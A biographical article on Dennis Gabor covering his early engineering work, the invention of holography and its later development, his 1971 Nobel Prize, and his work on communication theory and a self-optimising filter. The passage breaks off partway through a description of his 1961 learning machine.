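# Dennis Gabor: engineer, inventor of holography and social forecaster

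## From Budapest to Rugby: training, first inventions and emigration, 1900–1946

Dennis Gabor (1900–1979) was a Hungarian-born electrical engineer and physicist who spent most of his working life in England. He invented holography, which records a light wave on a photographic plate so fully that a second beam of light can rebuild the wave and produce a three-dimensional image. He won the 1971 Nobel Prize in Physics for this work. He also developed lamps and television tubes, wrote on the theory of communication, and from 1958 gave much of his time to the future of industrial society.

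### Budapest and Berlin

Gabor was the eldest of three sons of Bertalan Gabor, who directed a coal-mining company, and Adrienne Kálmán, a former actress. In the autobiography printed in the Nobel Foundation's *Dennis Gabor* (1971), he says that his love of physics began suddenly when he was fifteen. He taught himself calculus and spent the next two years working through Chwolson's textbook, the largest physics text of the day. He was fascinated by Ernst Abbe's theory of how a microscope forms an image and by Gabriel Lippmann's colour photography, which records colour through the interference of light waves. Both subjects are closely related to his work on holography thirty years later. He and his brother George fitted out a small laboratory at home. The Imperial College Archives' *Dennis Gabor F.R.S*, a catalogue of his papers, records that in 1915 the two boys built an epidiascope (a projector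 for opaque pictures) and a Tesla coil, and experimented with X-rays.

He nevertheless chose engineering. Physics was not a profession in Hungary outside about half a dozen university chairs, and he thought it presumptuous to count on getting one. After military service in Italy, he enrolled in mechanical engineering at the technical university in Budapest in 1918. He left in his third year because he did not want to register for military service under a government he considered reactionary, according to the *Dictionary of Scientific Biography* entry *Gabor, Dennis*. From 1921 he studied electrical engineering at the Technische Hochschule (technical university) in Berlin, where he received his diploma in 1924 and his doctorate in 1927.

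In Berlin, Gabor returned to the physics he had given up. He went to the University of Berlin as often as he could, at a time when Albert Einstein, Max Planck, Walther Nernst and Max von Laue were all there. His friends were other Hungarians abroad, among them the mathematician John von Neumann, the physicists Eugene Wigner and Leo Szilard, the chemist Michael Polanyi and the engineer Peter Goldmark, with whom he would work again in old age. Electrical engineering remained his profession, but he described his work as almost always applied physics, which was already true of his doctorate.

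### The oscillograph and its coil

Gabor's doctoral problem came from the power industry. Lightning sends fast voltage surges along high-voltage lines, and these often did considerable damage. To protect a line, engineers first had to know what a surge looked like, but no instrument with a moving needle could follow one. A cathode-ray oscillograph could in principle, because it records electrical changes by deflecting a beam of electrons onto a screen or photographic plate, and electrons are light enough to respond almost at once.

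The first difficulty was that a surge gives no warning, so the instrument has to start itself. According to the Franklin Institute's *Dennis Gabor*, Gabor made the oscillograph record transients automatically by using a bistable circuit, which rests in either of two states until a signal flips it. The second difficulty was that electrons spread out as they leave the cathode, producing a broad, faint spot that leaves no readable trace when it moves at high speed. The instrument therefore has to focus them into a small, bright point.

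The usual remedy was a long coil around the tube. In its nearly uniform field, each electron follows a helix and returns to the field line it started on after a full turn. Gabor instead used a short coil encased in iron, with a gap only near the axis. According to Mulvey (1984), in *Magnetic Electron Lenses II*, Gabor did this mainly to keep stray magnetic field away from the cathode at one end and the deflecting plates at the other. The coil also focused the beam very well, but Gabor could not adequately explain why. Mulvey adds that, for this reason, historians do not generally credit him with inventing the magnetic electron lens.

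He had made a coil whose field focuses an electron beam as a glass lens focuses light. When an electron enters off the axis, the spreading field at the mouth of the coil sets it turning around the axis. This motion carries it across the main field, which runs along the axis, and the resulting force pushes it inward. The speed of turning is proportional to the field, and the inward push is proportional to both that speed and the field, so the push grows with the square of the field. The push is also proportional to the electron's distance from the axis. Electrons twice as far out therefore bend inward twice as much, and all of them cross the axis at nearly the same point. Reversing the current reverses the direction of turning, but the push still points inward. Gabor (1948) concluded in *The Electron Microscope* that a magnetic lens always converges the beam.

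For a coil that is short compared with its focal length, the result is the thin-lens formula:

1/f = (e/8mV) ∫B² dz

Here f is the focal length, e and m are the electron's charge and mass, V is the voltage that accelerated it, B is the magnetic field on the axis and z is distance along the axis. LMU Munich's *Electrons in an inhomogeneous magnetic field* gives the same formula with the electron's kinetic energy in place of the voltage.

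The iron mattered because the lens's strength depends on the square of the field. For electrons accelerated through 50,000 volts and a field of 0.05 tesla over 2 centimetres, e/8mV is about 440,000 and ∫B² dz is 0.00005, in metric units, so 1/f is about 22 per metre and the focal length about 4.5 centimetres. If the same total field, ∫B dz, is spread over 20 centimetres, the field drops to 0.005 tesla. Its square falls a hundredfold but the region is only ten times longer, so the lens is ten times weaker, with a focal length of about 45 centimetres. Both arrangements need the same current through the same number of turns, roughly 800 ampere-turns, because that product alone fixes the total field. The iron, which Gabor had added as a screen, squeezed the field into a short gap and so gave him a stronger lens for the same number of ampere-turns.

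### The microscope he did not build

Hans Busch, a physicist at Jena, supplied the explanation in 1926. He calculated the paths of electrons through the field of a short coil and found that the coil acts on them as a convex glass lens acts on light, with a focal length that the current controls. Experimenters had placed coils of this general kind around cathode-ray tubes since 1899, and Gabor later remarked in his book that they had held an electron lens in their hands for more than 25 years without noticing. He did not mention there that he had been one of them. The excuse he offered was that the tubes contained gas, which made it easy to blame anything odd on the gas discharge.

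If a coil acts as a lens for electrons, two coils in a row should make a microscope. Gabor remembered Berlin physicists discussing the idea as early as 1927. It was attractive because Louis de Broglie had proposed in 1924 that moving electrons behave as waves. A light microscope cannot separate details much finer than half a wavelength of light, and the wavelength of fast electrons is about a hundred thousand times shorter.

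Gabor discussed building an electron microscope with Szilard in 1928, but accounts of the conversation differ. According to *Gabor, Dennis*, Gabor told Szilard that he had the expertise to build one. According to Invention & Technology's *Making The Invisible Visible*, Szilard urged the project on him at the Café Wien, and Gabor asked what use it would be, since "everything under the electron beam would burn to a cinder". Both versions go back to Gabor's own recollections, and they are compatible, since he could have known how to build the instrument and still doubted that it was worth building. He did not pursue the idea, and later explained that finishing his doctorate had left him "temporarily allergic" to electrons.

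The objection was reasonable. Ruska (1986), in *The Development of the Electron Microscope and of Electron Microscopy*, recalled that in the first instrument even platinum and molybdenum grids burnt up at the beam strength needed to magnify them about 17 times. Ernst Ruska had joined a group under Max Knoll at the Technische Hochschule in Berlin in 1928 to develop a cathode-ray oscillograph for measuring fast electrical processes on power lines. Gabor had just solved a version of the same problem there for his doctorate. Ruska's first task was to find out how the diameter of the writing spot depended on the coil, so he tested Busch's theory. Busch had checked it only against measurements he had made sixteen years earlier, and the agreement was poor. Ruska got a better fit, and by 1929 he had used electrons to form sharp images of a hole 0.3 millimetres across. In April 1931 he placed a second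 coil behind the first and magnified the image again. When Knoll lectured on the work that June, he and Ruska avoided the words "electron microscope" because they did not want to be accused of showmanship.

Knoll and Ruska had not heard of de Broglie's waves when they began, and hoped that electrons were very small. When Ruska learned of the waves in the summer of 1931, he was disappointed, since a wavelength would again limit resolution, but he cheered up once he had worked out how short it was. Gabor had the coil and knew people who understood the theory, so ignorance does not explain why he failed to invent the electron microscope. Ruska was still working on the oscillograph and had a practical reason to study the spot, whereas Gabor had finished with his and moved on to lamps.

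Ruska derived the idea of an iron casing from Busch's equation, which implied that a shorter field would need fewer ampere-turns, and according to Mulvey the two coils of 1931 had no iron at all, so the first microscope was also not just Gabor's coil with a second one added. Iron became decisive a little later, in a lens whose iron pole pieces squeezed the field into a narrow gap. Ruska and Bodo von Borries applied for a patent on it in 1932. By August 1933 Ruska had measured focal lengths of 3 millimetres with it, and the microscope he finished that November magnified 12,000 times and surpassed the light microscope. Gabor had been stopped by the worry that the beam would burn the specimen to a cinder. Ladislaus Marton, who was building microscopes in Brussels, replied bluntly to that worry, "Let it burn, but let us look at the cinder." Ruska found with his new microscope that a very thin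 specimen heats up far less, because it shows contrast by scattering electrons out of the beam and does not have to absorb them.

Gabor's friend Szilard patented his own electron microscope design in 1931, and in May of that year Reinhold Rudenberg, research director of Siemens-Schuckert, the sister company of Gabor's employer, also applied for a patent on the microscope. Gabor never forgave himself for missing the invention, and his regret influenced much of his later research, including the attempt to improve the electron microscope that led him to holography.

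### The lamp at Siemens

Gabor joined Siemens & Halske, the Berlin electrical firm, in 1927 and worked in its physics laboratory on lamps that make light by passing a current through vapour. His interest in them came partly from a private project. Some biologists claimed that growing onion roots gave off "mitogenic rays" that made other cells divide. Gabor tried to detect the rays and used mercury lamps to see whether he could set off cell division himself. His work on the lamps proved fruitful, although his research on the rays did not.

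While trying unsuccessfully to make a cadmium lamp, Gabor invented a high-pressure mercury lamp in a quartz tube, which he called the first of his successful inventions and an exercise in serendipity. The vapour in it was superheated, meaning that no liquid mercury remained. While liquid is present, a little extra heat evaporates more of it and the pressure climbs steeply; once it has all evaporated, the pressure rises only gently and the lamp runs steadily. Quartz withstands the heat, but it expands much less than metal when it warms, so a solid wire carrying current through the wall tends to crack it. Gabor instead sealed in a thin tape of molybdenum, which can deform under the strain without breaking the joint. This was the most widely used of his inventions before holography. In his Nobel Foundation autobiography he put the number of street lamps using it in the millions, and the Franklin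 Institute says the tape seal is still used in all high-pressure quartz mercury lamps.

### Emigration and the second lamp

Hitler came to power in January 1933, and Gabor's contract with Siemens ended within weeks. His family was of Jewish origin, though it had adopted the Lutheran faith in 1918. He returned briefly to Hungary. England was still in the depression and foreigners had great trouble finding work there, but Gabor used his patents on a new lamp to negotiate an inventor's agreement with British Thomson-Houston, an electrical manufacturer at Rugby in Warwickshire. He came to England in 1934 under this agreement to improve the lamp.

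Gabor's tube was a good commercial idea because it could run directly on the mains. In an ordinary gas discharge, the gas conducts better as the current rises, so the voltage across the tube falls. Such a tube needs extra equipment to limit the current, because if connected straight to the mains it would draw more and more until something failed. Gabor's tube had a positive characteristic, meaning that the voltage across it rose with the current, as it does in a plain resistor. It failed as a lamp because most of its output was short-wave ultraviolet, which has to be turned into visible light by a fluorescent coating, and the powders available at the time did this too inefficiently.

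The agreement ended in 1937, and the company appointed Gabor to its permanent staff. He was the only refugee its research laboratory employed. In 1936 he had married Marjorie Butler, a fellow employee. Patents remained central to his work. *Gabor, Dennis* puts the total at more than a hundred over his career, and the Royal Society catalogue lists a study of them that P. G. Tanner and T. E. Allibone published in 1997.

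### A hut outside the fence

The war cut him off from his colleagues. Most of the laboratory's work became secret, and from 1939 to 1945 Gabor was kept out of it. The company built him a hut on the edge of the restricted area, which he could reach only by a prescribed route. *Nature* was the only scientific journal he could get regularly. His father, who had influenced him greatly, died in Hungary in 1942. Gabor later called the Rugby years sterile and at times depressing.

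His list of publications doesn't fit easily with the word "sterile". The Imperial College Archives hold a pamphlet on electron optics from June 1943, a long paper on energy conversion in electronic devices that he first submitted that November, a lecture on the dynamics of electron beams from April 1944 and a Royal Society paper on swarms of electrons from the same year. His theory of communication followed in 1946. Most of this work was theoretical and could be done in a hut with one journal. The practical project he was supposed to be working on, detecting infrared radiation, went badly.

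Gabor became a British citizen in 1946, according to the Imperial College Archives, which hold his papers. *Gabor, Dennis* gives the year as 1947, but the archival date is safer.

By then Gabor had returned to the electron microscope, the instrument he had missed. He lectured on it to the Cambridge University Physics Society on 4 March 1943 and expanded the lecture into a book. In the revised edition, he reported that the microscope's resolution had stalled at about 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), which was too coarse to show the separate atoms in a crystal. He compared this limit to a brick wall and devoted the last chapters to ways of overcoming it.

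## Holography: from a better electron microscope to the 1971 Nobel Prize

### Why the electron microscope stalled

A fault in the lenses limited the resolution of electron microscopes. The electrons in a microscope of 1947 had a wavelength of about 1/20 Å, far smaller than an atom, yet in practice the instrument resolved only about 12 Å, according to Gabor's Nobel lecture, *Holography, 1948-1971* (Gabor, 1971). Theorists estimated that the best possible lens would reach 4 Å, but Gabor needed about 2 Å to see the rows of atoms in a crystal.

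The fault was spherical aberration: rays through the edge of a lens focus at a different point from rays through its centre. Opticians cancel it in glass by combining converging and diverging lenses, but a magnetic lens always converges, and the German physicist Otto Scherzer had pointed out in 1936 that round electron lenses cannot escape the problem. The remaining option was to narrow the aperture and keep only the rays near the axis. A narrow aperture, however, increases diffraction, the spreading of a wave after it passes through an opening. If λ is the wavelength and α the half-angle of the cone of rays that the lens accepts, then roughly

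diffraction error = 0.6 λ/α

spherical aberration error = constant × α³

Gabor put the best compromise at an α of about 0.005 radians, where the two errors are about equal, at roughly 6 Å each. Doubling the aperture halves the diffraction error to 3 Å but multiplies the aberration error by eight, to nearly 50 Å.

Better lenses would have improved resolution only very slowly. Setting the two errors equal shows that the resolution limit varies only as the fourth root of the aberration constant, so a tenfold gain in resolution requires a ten-thousandfold reduction in aberration. Gabor (1948), in *A New Microscopic Principle*, called this "a practically hopeless task". A student of Scherzer's built a first corrector in 1951, but according to Datta, Kobri M. and Mahato (2026), in *Fundamentals and applications of aberration corrected high resolution transmission electron microscopy*, useful ones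 took about forty more years of work.

### The idea of Easter 1947

By his own account, Gabor found a way round the problem at Easter 1947, while waiting for a court at his tennis club. Johnston (2005), in *From white elephant to Nobel Prize*, a history drawn largely from the participants' letters, warns that nearly all accounts of that moment date from many years later. Gabor's idea was to take a bad picture with the electron microscope, provided that the plate recorded all the information in the wave, and then correct the picture with light, for which opticians can make almost perfect lenses.

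The difficulty was recording phase, the position of a wave in its cycle of crests and troughs. A photographic plate responds only to intensity, so a wave leaves the same mark whatever its phase. Gabor added a second, undisturbed wave, called the reference wave, for comparison. The plate receives more energy where the two waves arrive in step and less where they don't, and the resulting fringes record the phase. This works only if the waves are coherent, meaning that they keep a fixed phase relation throughout the exposure.

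The algebra is short. Let R be the reference wave and O the object wave at a point on the plate, each written as a complex number whose length is the amplitude and whose angle is the phase. The plate records the intensity of their sum:

|R + O|² = |R|² + |O|² + R\*O + RO\*

The star marks the complex conjugate, which is the same wave with its phase reversed. Suppose that the developed plate transmits light in proportion to this intensity. If R alone now illuminates it, the light that emerges is

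R|R + O|² = (|R|² + |O|²)R + |R|²O + R²O\*

The first term is the reference beam continuing straight on, slightly uneven. In the second, |R|² is constant if the reference beam is uniform, so the term reproduces the object wave O with its amplitude and phase intact. A viewer looking through the plate receives the wave the object would have sent, and so sees the object in its original place and in three dimensions. The last term, R²O\*, produces a second image that Gabor did not want.

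A numerical example shows where that second image comes from. Suppose the reference wave has amplitude R = 1 and the object wave has amplitude 0.1 and phase φ. Alone, the object wave has an intensity of 0.01, whatever φ is. Together with the reference wave, the intensity is 1.01 + 0.2 cos φ, which ranges from 0.81 to 1.21, so even a weak wave leaves strong fringes. But cos φ is the same for φ and −φ, so a wave that leads the reference produces the same intensity as one that lags by the same amount. Illuminating the plate again produces both waves.

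Gabor called the record a hologram, from the Greek *holos*, "whole". In the design he patented in December 1947, the magnetic lenses stood in front of the specimen and nothing stood between the specimen and the plate, so the aberration was in R. He planned to enlarge the electron hologram about a hundred thousand times, the ratio of the light's wavelength to the electrons', and illuminate it with a light beam whose optics had the same aberration. The aberration then cancels in |R|²O, and a detail 1 Å across appears a hundredth of a millimetre across.

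Gabor was careful to credit the work he had built on. Lawrence Bragg, who had shared a Nobel Prize for working out crystal structures with X-rays, had shown him an "X-ray microscope" in which light shone through a copy of a crystal's X-ray diffraction pattern forms a picture of the crystal. That gave Gabor the idea of working in two steps, each with a different kind of wave. Bragg's method recorded no phases, so it worked only for crystals in which the phases were all alike. Neither man knew that the Polish physicist Mieczysław Wolfke had proposed the same method in 1920. Gabor took the idea of a coherent background from Frits Zernike, a Dutch physicist who used one to make the phase errors of lenses visible. Gabor himself added reconstruction. The biographical article *Gabor, Dennis* describes another debt, which the Nobel lecture omits. James Hillier and Edward Ramberg had seen electrons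 interfere at the edges of thin membranes, and Gabor knew of their results before they published them early in 1947.

### A lamp, a pinhole and three names

British Thomson-Houston had no business in optics, but a sister company made electron microscopes. Gabor thought it lucky that his idea had come through electron microscopes, because this gave his research director a reason to allow optical experiments. Permission still took two months. In July 1947 Gabor and his assistant Ivor Williams, neither of whom had any experience in optics, began to test the principle using light in both steps.

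They needed coherent light, and the best compromise between coherence and brightness was a high-pressure mercury lamp. Its coherence length, the largest path difference at which two parts of the beam still interfere, was 0.1 millimetre, or about 200 wavelengths. To make the light behave as though it came from a single point, they passed one colour of it through a pinhole 3 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) wide. This left enough light to record objects about a millimetre wide in holograms about a centimetre wide, with exposures of a few minutes on the fastest plates they could buy. According to BBVA OpenMind's *Dennis Gabor, "Father of Holography"*, the first published hologram was of a transparency 1.4 millimetres wide bearing the names of Huygens, Young and Fresnel, who had developed the wave theory of light.

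Because the coherence length was short, the fringes vanished if the object and reference waves took routes that differed by more than a tenth of a millimetre. Gabor therefore put everything on one axis and used the light that passed straight through the clear parts of the transparency as his reference. This restricted him to objects that were mostly clear, such as thin lettering. It also put both images on the same line of sight, so anyone focusing on one saw the other as a blur around it.

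Gordon Rogers, a physicist at Dundee who became the most persistent of Gabor's early followers, found the clearest way to picture this. The hologram of a single point is a set of concentric rings, known to opticians as a zone plate, which acts as a converging and a diverging lens at once. The hologram of a whole object is many overlapping sets of these rings, each with two foci on opposite sides of the plate.

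Gabor thought he had a remedy for the case he cared about, in which R contains the aberration. R² then contains it twice, so correcting the first image leaves the second with double the aberration, which blurs it until it almost disappears. He tested this in 1948 with a microscope objective mounted backwards, a lens at least ten times too poor for the detail he wanted, and obtained a sharp reconstruction with hardly a trace of the second image.

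### What the referees made of it

Bragg saw the first hazy reconstructions in December 1947 and supported Gabor from then on, although he admitted it was "still rather a miracle to me that it should work". Gabor told the physicist Max Born that nothing had made him happier in twenty years. Gabor published a short note in *Nature* in May 1948, and Bragg then presented Gabor's long paper, *Microscopy by Reconstructed Wave-Fronts* (1949), to the Royal Society.

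All three referees recommended publication in their *Referee's reports*, but none of them covered the whole subject. Burch (1948) wanted at least the part on light published, and asked Gabor to separate what should work from what did. Finch (1948) called the paper original but too long, and saw no reason why the untested ideas should fail. Smith (1948) corrected some of the mathematics but did not feel competent to judge the electrical part. A fourth physicist, Plaskett (1948), declined to judge the paper in a *Letter* to David Christie Martin at the Society, and suggested asking Born. Bragg had warned Gabor that "few people will read it thoroughly". Burch's request was shrewd, because Gabor had demonstrated the optical half of his microscope but had not yet made a hologram with electrons.

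### Aldermaston

The research laboratory of Associated Electrical Industries, the parent company, took on that task at Aldermaston in Berkshire. T. E. Allibone directed the laboratory, and Michael Haine, James Dyson and Tom Mulvey did the work. Gabor, who had moved to Imperial College in 1949, was a consultant. The government's Department of Scientific and Industrial Research funded the project with its first research grant to an industrial laboratory.

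In March 1950 Haine reported a hologram with seven or eight fringes across the picture, about the best the group ever made. The outer fringes carry the finest detail but are also the faintest and most closely spaced, so any movement during the exposure wipes them out first. Coherent electron beams were so weak that an exposure could last half an hour. Allibone later described how the group had to keep the specimen clean and still to within about 1 Å for that whole time, and hold 100,000 volts steady to a tenth of a volt. By 1953 they had shown that electron holograms could be reconstructed, but the images were no better than those the same microscope gave directly. The work lapsed that year, and the company closed it down in 1955.

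Gabor took this badly. In 1954 he wrote to Allibone that his scientific reputation was at stake and that he did not like being "the bright boy who produces brilliant dud ideas". Allibone included the project in a 1958 public talk on the laboratory's white elephants, but added that what the group had learned went into a commercial microscope with a resolution of 5 Å.

The two men quarrelled over the cause in 1961. Gabor had written in *New Scientist* that vibration and stray magnetic fields were to blame. Allibone replied that the second image would have ruined the method even without them, and Datta and colleagues still give the second image as the reason Gabor gave up. The evidence supports Gabor on what stopped the work. Allibone's own account of 1958 is a list of mechanical and electrical troubles, and the group never had a hologram good enough for the second image to be its main fault.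 For low-energy electron holography, a present-day method that keeps Gabor's single axis, *How to image single isolated atoms by using coherent low-energy electrons* (2025) also names vibration, of the sample or the source, as the presumed main reason why resolution falls short of theory. Allibone may still have been right that the second image would have been the next obstacle, because Gabor had shown his remedy for it only with light.

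Gabor conceded in his Nobel lecture that he had made a more basic mistake by starting too early. Holography removes the limit set by aberration, but in 1950 the electron microscope had not yet reached that limit.

Other attempts faded around the same time. Albert Baez, Paul Kirkpatrick and Hussein El-Sum in California tried to make holograms with X-rays, but their best source produced only one fringe. At Imperial College, Gabor and his student W. P. Goss built a light microscope that took two holograms with reference waves a quarter of a cycle apart. In the example above, one hologram records cos φ and the other sin φ, so together they determine the phase unambiguously. The microscope needed extremely delicate prisms, and no manufacturer wanted it. By 1956 Rogers was content to let the subject "die a natural death".

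### Michigan and Leningrad

Radar research revived holography. Emmett Leith, an engineer at the University of Michigan's Willow Run Laboratory, was working on a classified system that recorded radar echoes on film and used light to turn them into a map. In September 1955 he realised that the light leaving the film was a copy of the original radar waves at a much shorter wavelength. He had arrived at Gabor's theory independently, and came across Gabor's work only a year later. In 1960 the laboratory hired Juris Upatnieks, who had no security clearance. According to Hecht's *Early Years of Holography*, Leith had him make Gabor's kind of hologram while he waited for clearance.

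Their holograms had the same second image, but Leith thought about it as a radio engineer. A signal carried on a radio wave appears in two frequency bands, one above the carrier frequency and one below, and engineers separate the bands by choosing a high enough carrier. The optical equivalent is to bring in the reference wave at an angle. If it meets the plate at a small angle θ, its phase advances steadily across the plate, and R can be written as exp(iax), where x is distance along the plate and a is proportional to θ. Then |R|²O is still O and travels in its original direction. The factor R² in the other term is exp(2iax), which turns the second image aside by 2θ. The leftover reference beam leaves at θ, between the two, so a viewer in the right place sees one clean image.

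Leith and Upatnieks made their first slanted-beam holograms with a mercury lamp, although Gabor said in his Nobel lecture that the long coherence length of the laser made this possible. They split the lamp's light with a diffraction grating. A grating bends each wavelength in proportion to its length, so the fringes of slightly different wavelengths fall in the same place and the lamp's poor coherence matters much less. Leith presented the results in October 1961. Upatnieks borrowed the beam of a helium-neon laser from a neighbouring room only after November 1962.

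The laser let Leith and Upatnieks record solid objects. Gabor estimated its coherence length at about 30 centimetres, some 3,000 times that of the mercury lamp, so light reflected from an object several centimetres deep could still interfere with a reference beam that had gone round it. The laser was also bright enough for the slow, fine-grained plates needed to record the very narrow fringes that a slanted beam produces. After a failed attempt in July 1963, they moved to a granite bench to keep out vibration and recorded a toy train filled with epoxy and glued to its track. At a meeting of the Optical Society of America in April 1964, members queued in a hotel corridor to see the hologram, and some looked round for a hidden projector.

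Yuri Denisyuk, at the Vavilov State Optical Institute in Leningrad, had meanwhile taken a different approach, also without a laser. He sent the reference and object waves into the emulsion from opposite sides. Waves that meet head-on form layers of strong and weak light about half a wavelength apart, and the developed silver preserves those layers. They strongly reflect only the colour that matches their spacing, so Denisyuk's holograms can be viewed in ordinary white light, without a laser. Lippmann's colour photography, which had fascinated Gabor as a boy, uses the same principle. Denisyuk published in Russian in 1962, and almost nobody noticed until three American laboratories discovered the effect independently in 1965.

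The common account that holography had to wait for the laser is about half right. The solution to the second image came out of radar theory and worked with a lamp, and Denisyuk's method also worked with a lamp. But without the laser, holography would have remained a way of copying small transparencies, and hundreds of laboratories were drawn into the field by images of solid objects that appeared to hang in space.

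Gabor also said that he had thought of the laser himself. In a footnote to his Nobel lecture, he wrote that in 1950, when he wanted a strong source of coherent light, he remembered hearing Einstein explain stimulated emission in Berlin in 1921. In stimulated emission, light passing an excited atom prompts it to emit more light in step. Gabor imagined a crystal with a reflecting coat that would be filled with energy through a small hole and discharged in one burst. He offered the idea as a doctoral problem to his best student, who turned it down as too risky.

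Gabor's story is plausible because he had the physics and the motive, but the evidence is thin. *Gabor, Dennis* dates the claim to 1963 and later, after Theodore Maiman had built the first laser in 1960, using a pulsed crystal much like the one Gabor described. Johnston also lists the light source's poor coherence among the explanations for holography's failure that Gabor gave only later. Even by his own account, Gabor did not know which crystal would work, and finding one was a large part of the invention.

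### The prize

By 1971 holography had an industry of sorts, and its most important use was finding hidden flaws. An inspector records a hologram of a tyre, warms the tyre slightly and records a second hologram on the same plate. When the reference beam lights the plate, it recreates the waves from both moments at once. The waves interfere, and each fringe on the image marks a movement of half a wavelength. A badly glued patch that rises only a few thousandths of a millimetre shows up as a cluster of rings.

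Gabor received the Medal of Honor of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in 1970, as ETHW's *Milestones:Invention of Holography, 1947* records. In 1971 he was the sole winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, "for his invention and development of the holographic method". Nobody seriously disputes that he invented holography, but other people did most of the development, and many in optics thought that Leith and Upatnieks should have shared the prize. Hecht reports two explanations for their exclusion, both guesses: that George Stroke, a rival of Leith's at Michigan, had talked down their part, and that the Nobel committee did not want to honour work from a military laboratory during the Vietnam War. Gabor gave Leith and Upatnieks a large place in his Nobel lecture and said that "an army of young, talented and enthusiastic researchers" had made his idea into a chapter of physics.

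Gabor still wanted to see atoms. He told his audience in Stockholm that the time was right to resume the programme that had failed at Aldermaston, because microscopes had reached the limit set by aberration and new electron sources gave a coherent beam thousands of times stronger. In April 1974 Lawrence Bartell, of the University of Michigan, wrote to him that his students had made holographic images of atoms and molecules in a gas, and Gabor at once began to design an electron microscope. A stroke that summer ended the work. Electron holography has since reached atomic resolution with a slanted reference beam, according to Datta and colleagues. Latychevskaia (2026) reports in *Ultra-low energy (20 – 300 eV) electron imaging and diffraction* that the lensless, single-axis form closest to Gabor's own has resolved single atoms on graphene but has reached a resolution of only 7 to 8 Å in biological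 molecules.

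## Imperial College: communication theory and a machine that learns

### The theory of communication

In 1946, the year before he thought of holography, Gabor published a long paper called "Theory of Communication", which he had written at Rugby. His practical aim was to find out how much an engineer can send through a telephone or radio channel in a given time. Engineers could describe a signal by plotting its strength against time, or by using Fourier analysis to split it into pure tones, each of which in theory lasts for ever. Gabor thought neither description fitted ordinary hearing, because a listener notices both the pitch of a note and when it sounds. He wanted to plot signals with time along one axis and frequency along the other.

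No signal can occupy a single point on that plane. Two tones of 100 and 101 hertz (cycles per second) take a full second to drift one cycle apart, so a burst lasting a tenth of a second gives almost no basis for telling them apart. The shorter a signal is, the less exact its frequency. The precise limit is

σt · σf ≥ 1/(4π)

where σt and σf are the standard deviations of the signal's energy in time and in frequency. A pulse with a spread of 10 milliseconds must have a frequency spread of at least 1/(4π × 0.01), or about 8 hertz. Halving the length of the pulse doubles that minimum.

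Only a tone with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) envelope reaches the limit. In complex notation it is

s(t) = exp[−(t − t₀)²/4σt²] · exp(2πif₀t)

where t₀ is the moment at which the pulse peaks and f₀ is its central frequency. Gabor called these pulses elementary signals. He wrote the limit itself as Δt·Δf ≥ 1/2, because he multiplied each standard deviation by √(2π), and 2π/(4π) is 1/2. On his scale the 10-millisecond pulse has a duration of about 25 milliseconds and a bandwidth of about 20 hertz. He suggested treating a signal that fills an area of 1/2 as a unit of information, and called it a "logon", according to the reference website The Information Philosopher.

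Quantum physicists had used the mathematics behind this inequality since the 1920s. In *Paper Request*, a posting to a hearing research mailing list, Weisser points to a relation between bandwidth and pulse length that the German engineer Karl Küpfmüller published in 1924. Gabor's contribution was to use the elementary signals as building blocks and to count them. If the plane is divided into cells of area 1, each cell needs two numbers, an amplitude and a phase. One second of speech in a telephone channel 3,000 hertz wide covers 3,000 cells, so 6,000 numbers describe it, however complicated the speech.

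This count does not measure how precise each number is. Claude Shannon's 1948 theory measures information in bits, and the number of bits depends on how many values a receiver can distinguish through the noise. Gabor addressed this in *Communication theory and physics* (1953) by giving each cell a "ladder" of distinguishable steps in intensity. He took the spacing of the steps from Einstein's law for the random fluctuations in the energy of radiation, so physics alone set a limit to how much information a signal could carry.

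Gabor (1946) also applied his count to published experiments on how finely people distinguish pitches and short intervals of time. He concluded that between about 60 and 1,000 hertz the ear registers nearly every second datum. This meant a telephone company would be sending twice as much as its customers could hear, and Gabor proposed ways of compressing speech into a narrower band. One used moving mechanical parts, and another worked electrically, using trains of bell-shaped pulses.

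His elementary signals have lasted better than the telephone schemes. The University of Cambridge's *Information Theory and Coding*, a computer science course, teaches them as the optimal compromise between time and frequency. In two dimensions the signal becomes a small patch of stripes that fades towards its edges, which the course notes describe as a standard filter for analysing images. It responds to stripes of one width and direction at one place, so it is useful for describing textures such as that of the iris. Di Scipio's *I quanta acustici di Gabor nelle tecnologie del suono e della musica* traces the influence of the same work on composers who build sounds from many very short grains. Users now generally pack the signals more densely than Gabor's one per cell, because at that spacing small errors in the data can cause large errors in the coefficients.

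### A filter that designs itself

Gabor moved to Imperial College in London in January 1949. According to the Science Museum Group's *Dennis Gabor 1900 - 1979*, he held the Mullard readership, became professor of applied electron physics in 1958 and retired in 1967. For the first time he had a steady supply of doctoral students, and the Franklin Institute counts about twenty investigations, mostly experimental, that he carried out with them. He also continued to work on communication, and in the autumn of 1951 he taught the subject at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which printed his *Lectures on communication theory* (1952).

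The next problem was how to recover a signal from noise. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, and Andrei Kolmogorov in Moscow had separately worked out the best linear filter. Its output is a weighted sum of present and past values of the input, with weights chosen to minimize the mean-square error. Their theory allowed for signals of unlimited bandwidth and needed difficult analysis. Gabor (1954) pointed out that real channels have limited bandwidth, so a finite list of samples describes the signal, as in his 1946 count. Finding the weights then means solving simultaneous linear equations.

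But the design of a linear filter uses very little information about the signal, only its correlations. For example, take a pulse of height 2 followed by one of height 1, and the same two pulses in reverse order. If an engineer multiplies each pair by a copy of itself and adds the products, both pairs give 5. If the copy is shifted by one step, both give 2. The two pairs are therefore equivalent in the linear theory. If the engineer instead squares the earlier value and multiplies it by the later one, the first pair gives 4 and the second gives 2. To use such differences, a filter has to include products and powers of the samples.

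The difficulty is the number of products. Ten samples give 55 products of two, counting squares, and 220 products of three. With the samples, that makes 285 terms, each with its own coefficient and equation. Before solving the equations, the designer needs an average for every pair of terms, about 40,000 in all. Gabor proposed to avoid this labour by building a learning filter, which "in effect designs itself". It would adjust its own coefficients during a training period before use. He thought that with a different training programme it might learn to recognise particular signals, perhaps including some speech sounds.

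### The machine of 1961

Seven years later the machine existed. Gabor, Wilby and Woodcock (1961), in *A universal non-linear filter, predictor and simulator which optimizes itself*, described an analogue computer, which represents numbers by electrical quantities and not by digits. It took 18 inputs, for example the last 18 samples of a fluctuating signal, and in about 2 milliseconds computed 94 terms made from their products and powers. It multiplied each term by an adjustable coefficient and added the results:

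output = Σ cᵢxᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + higher terms

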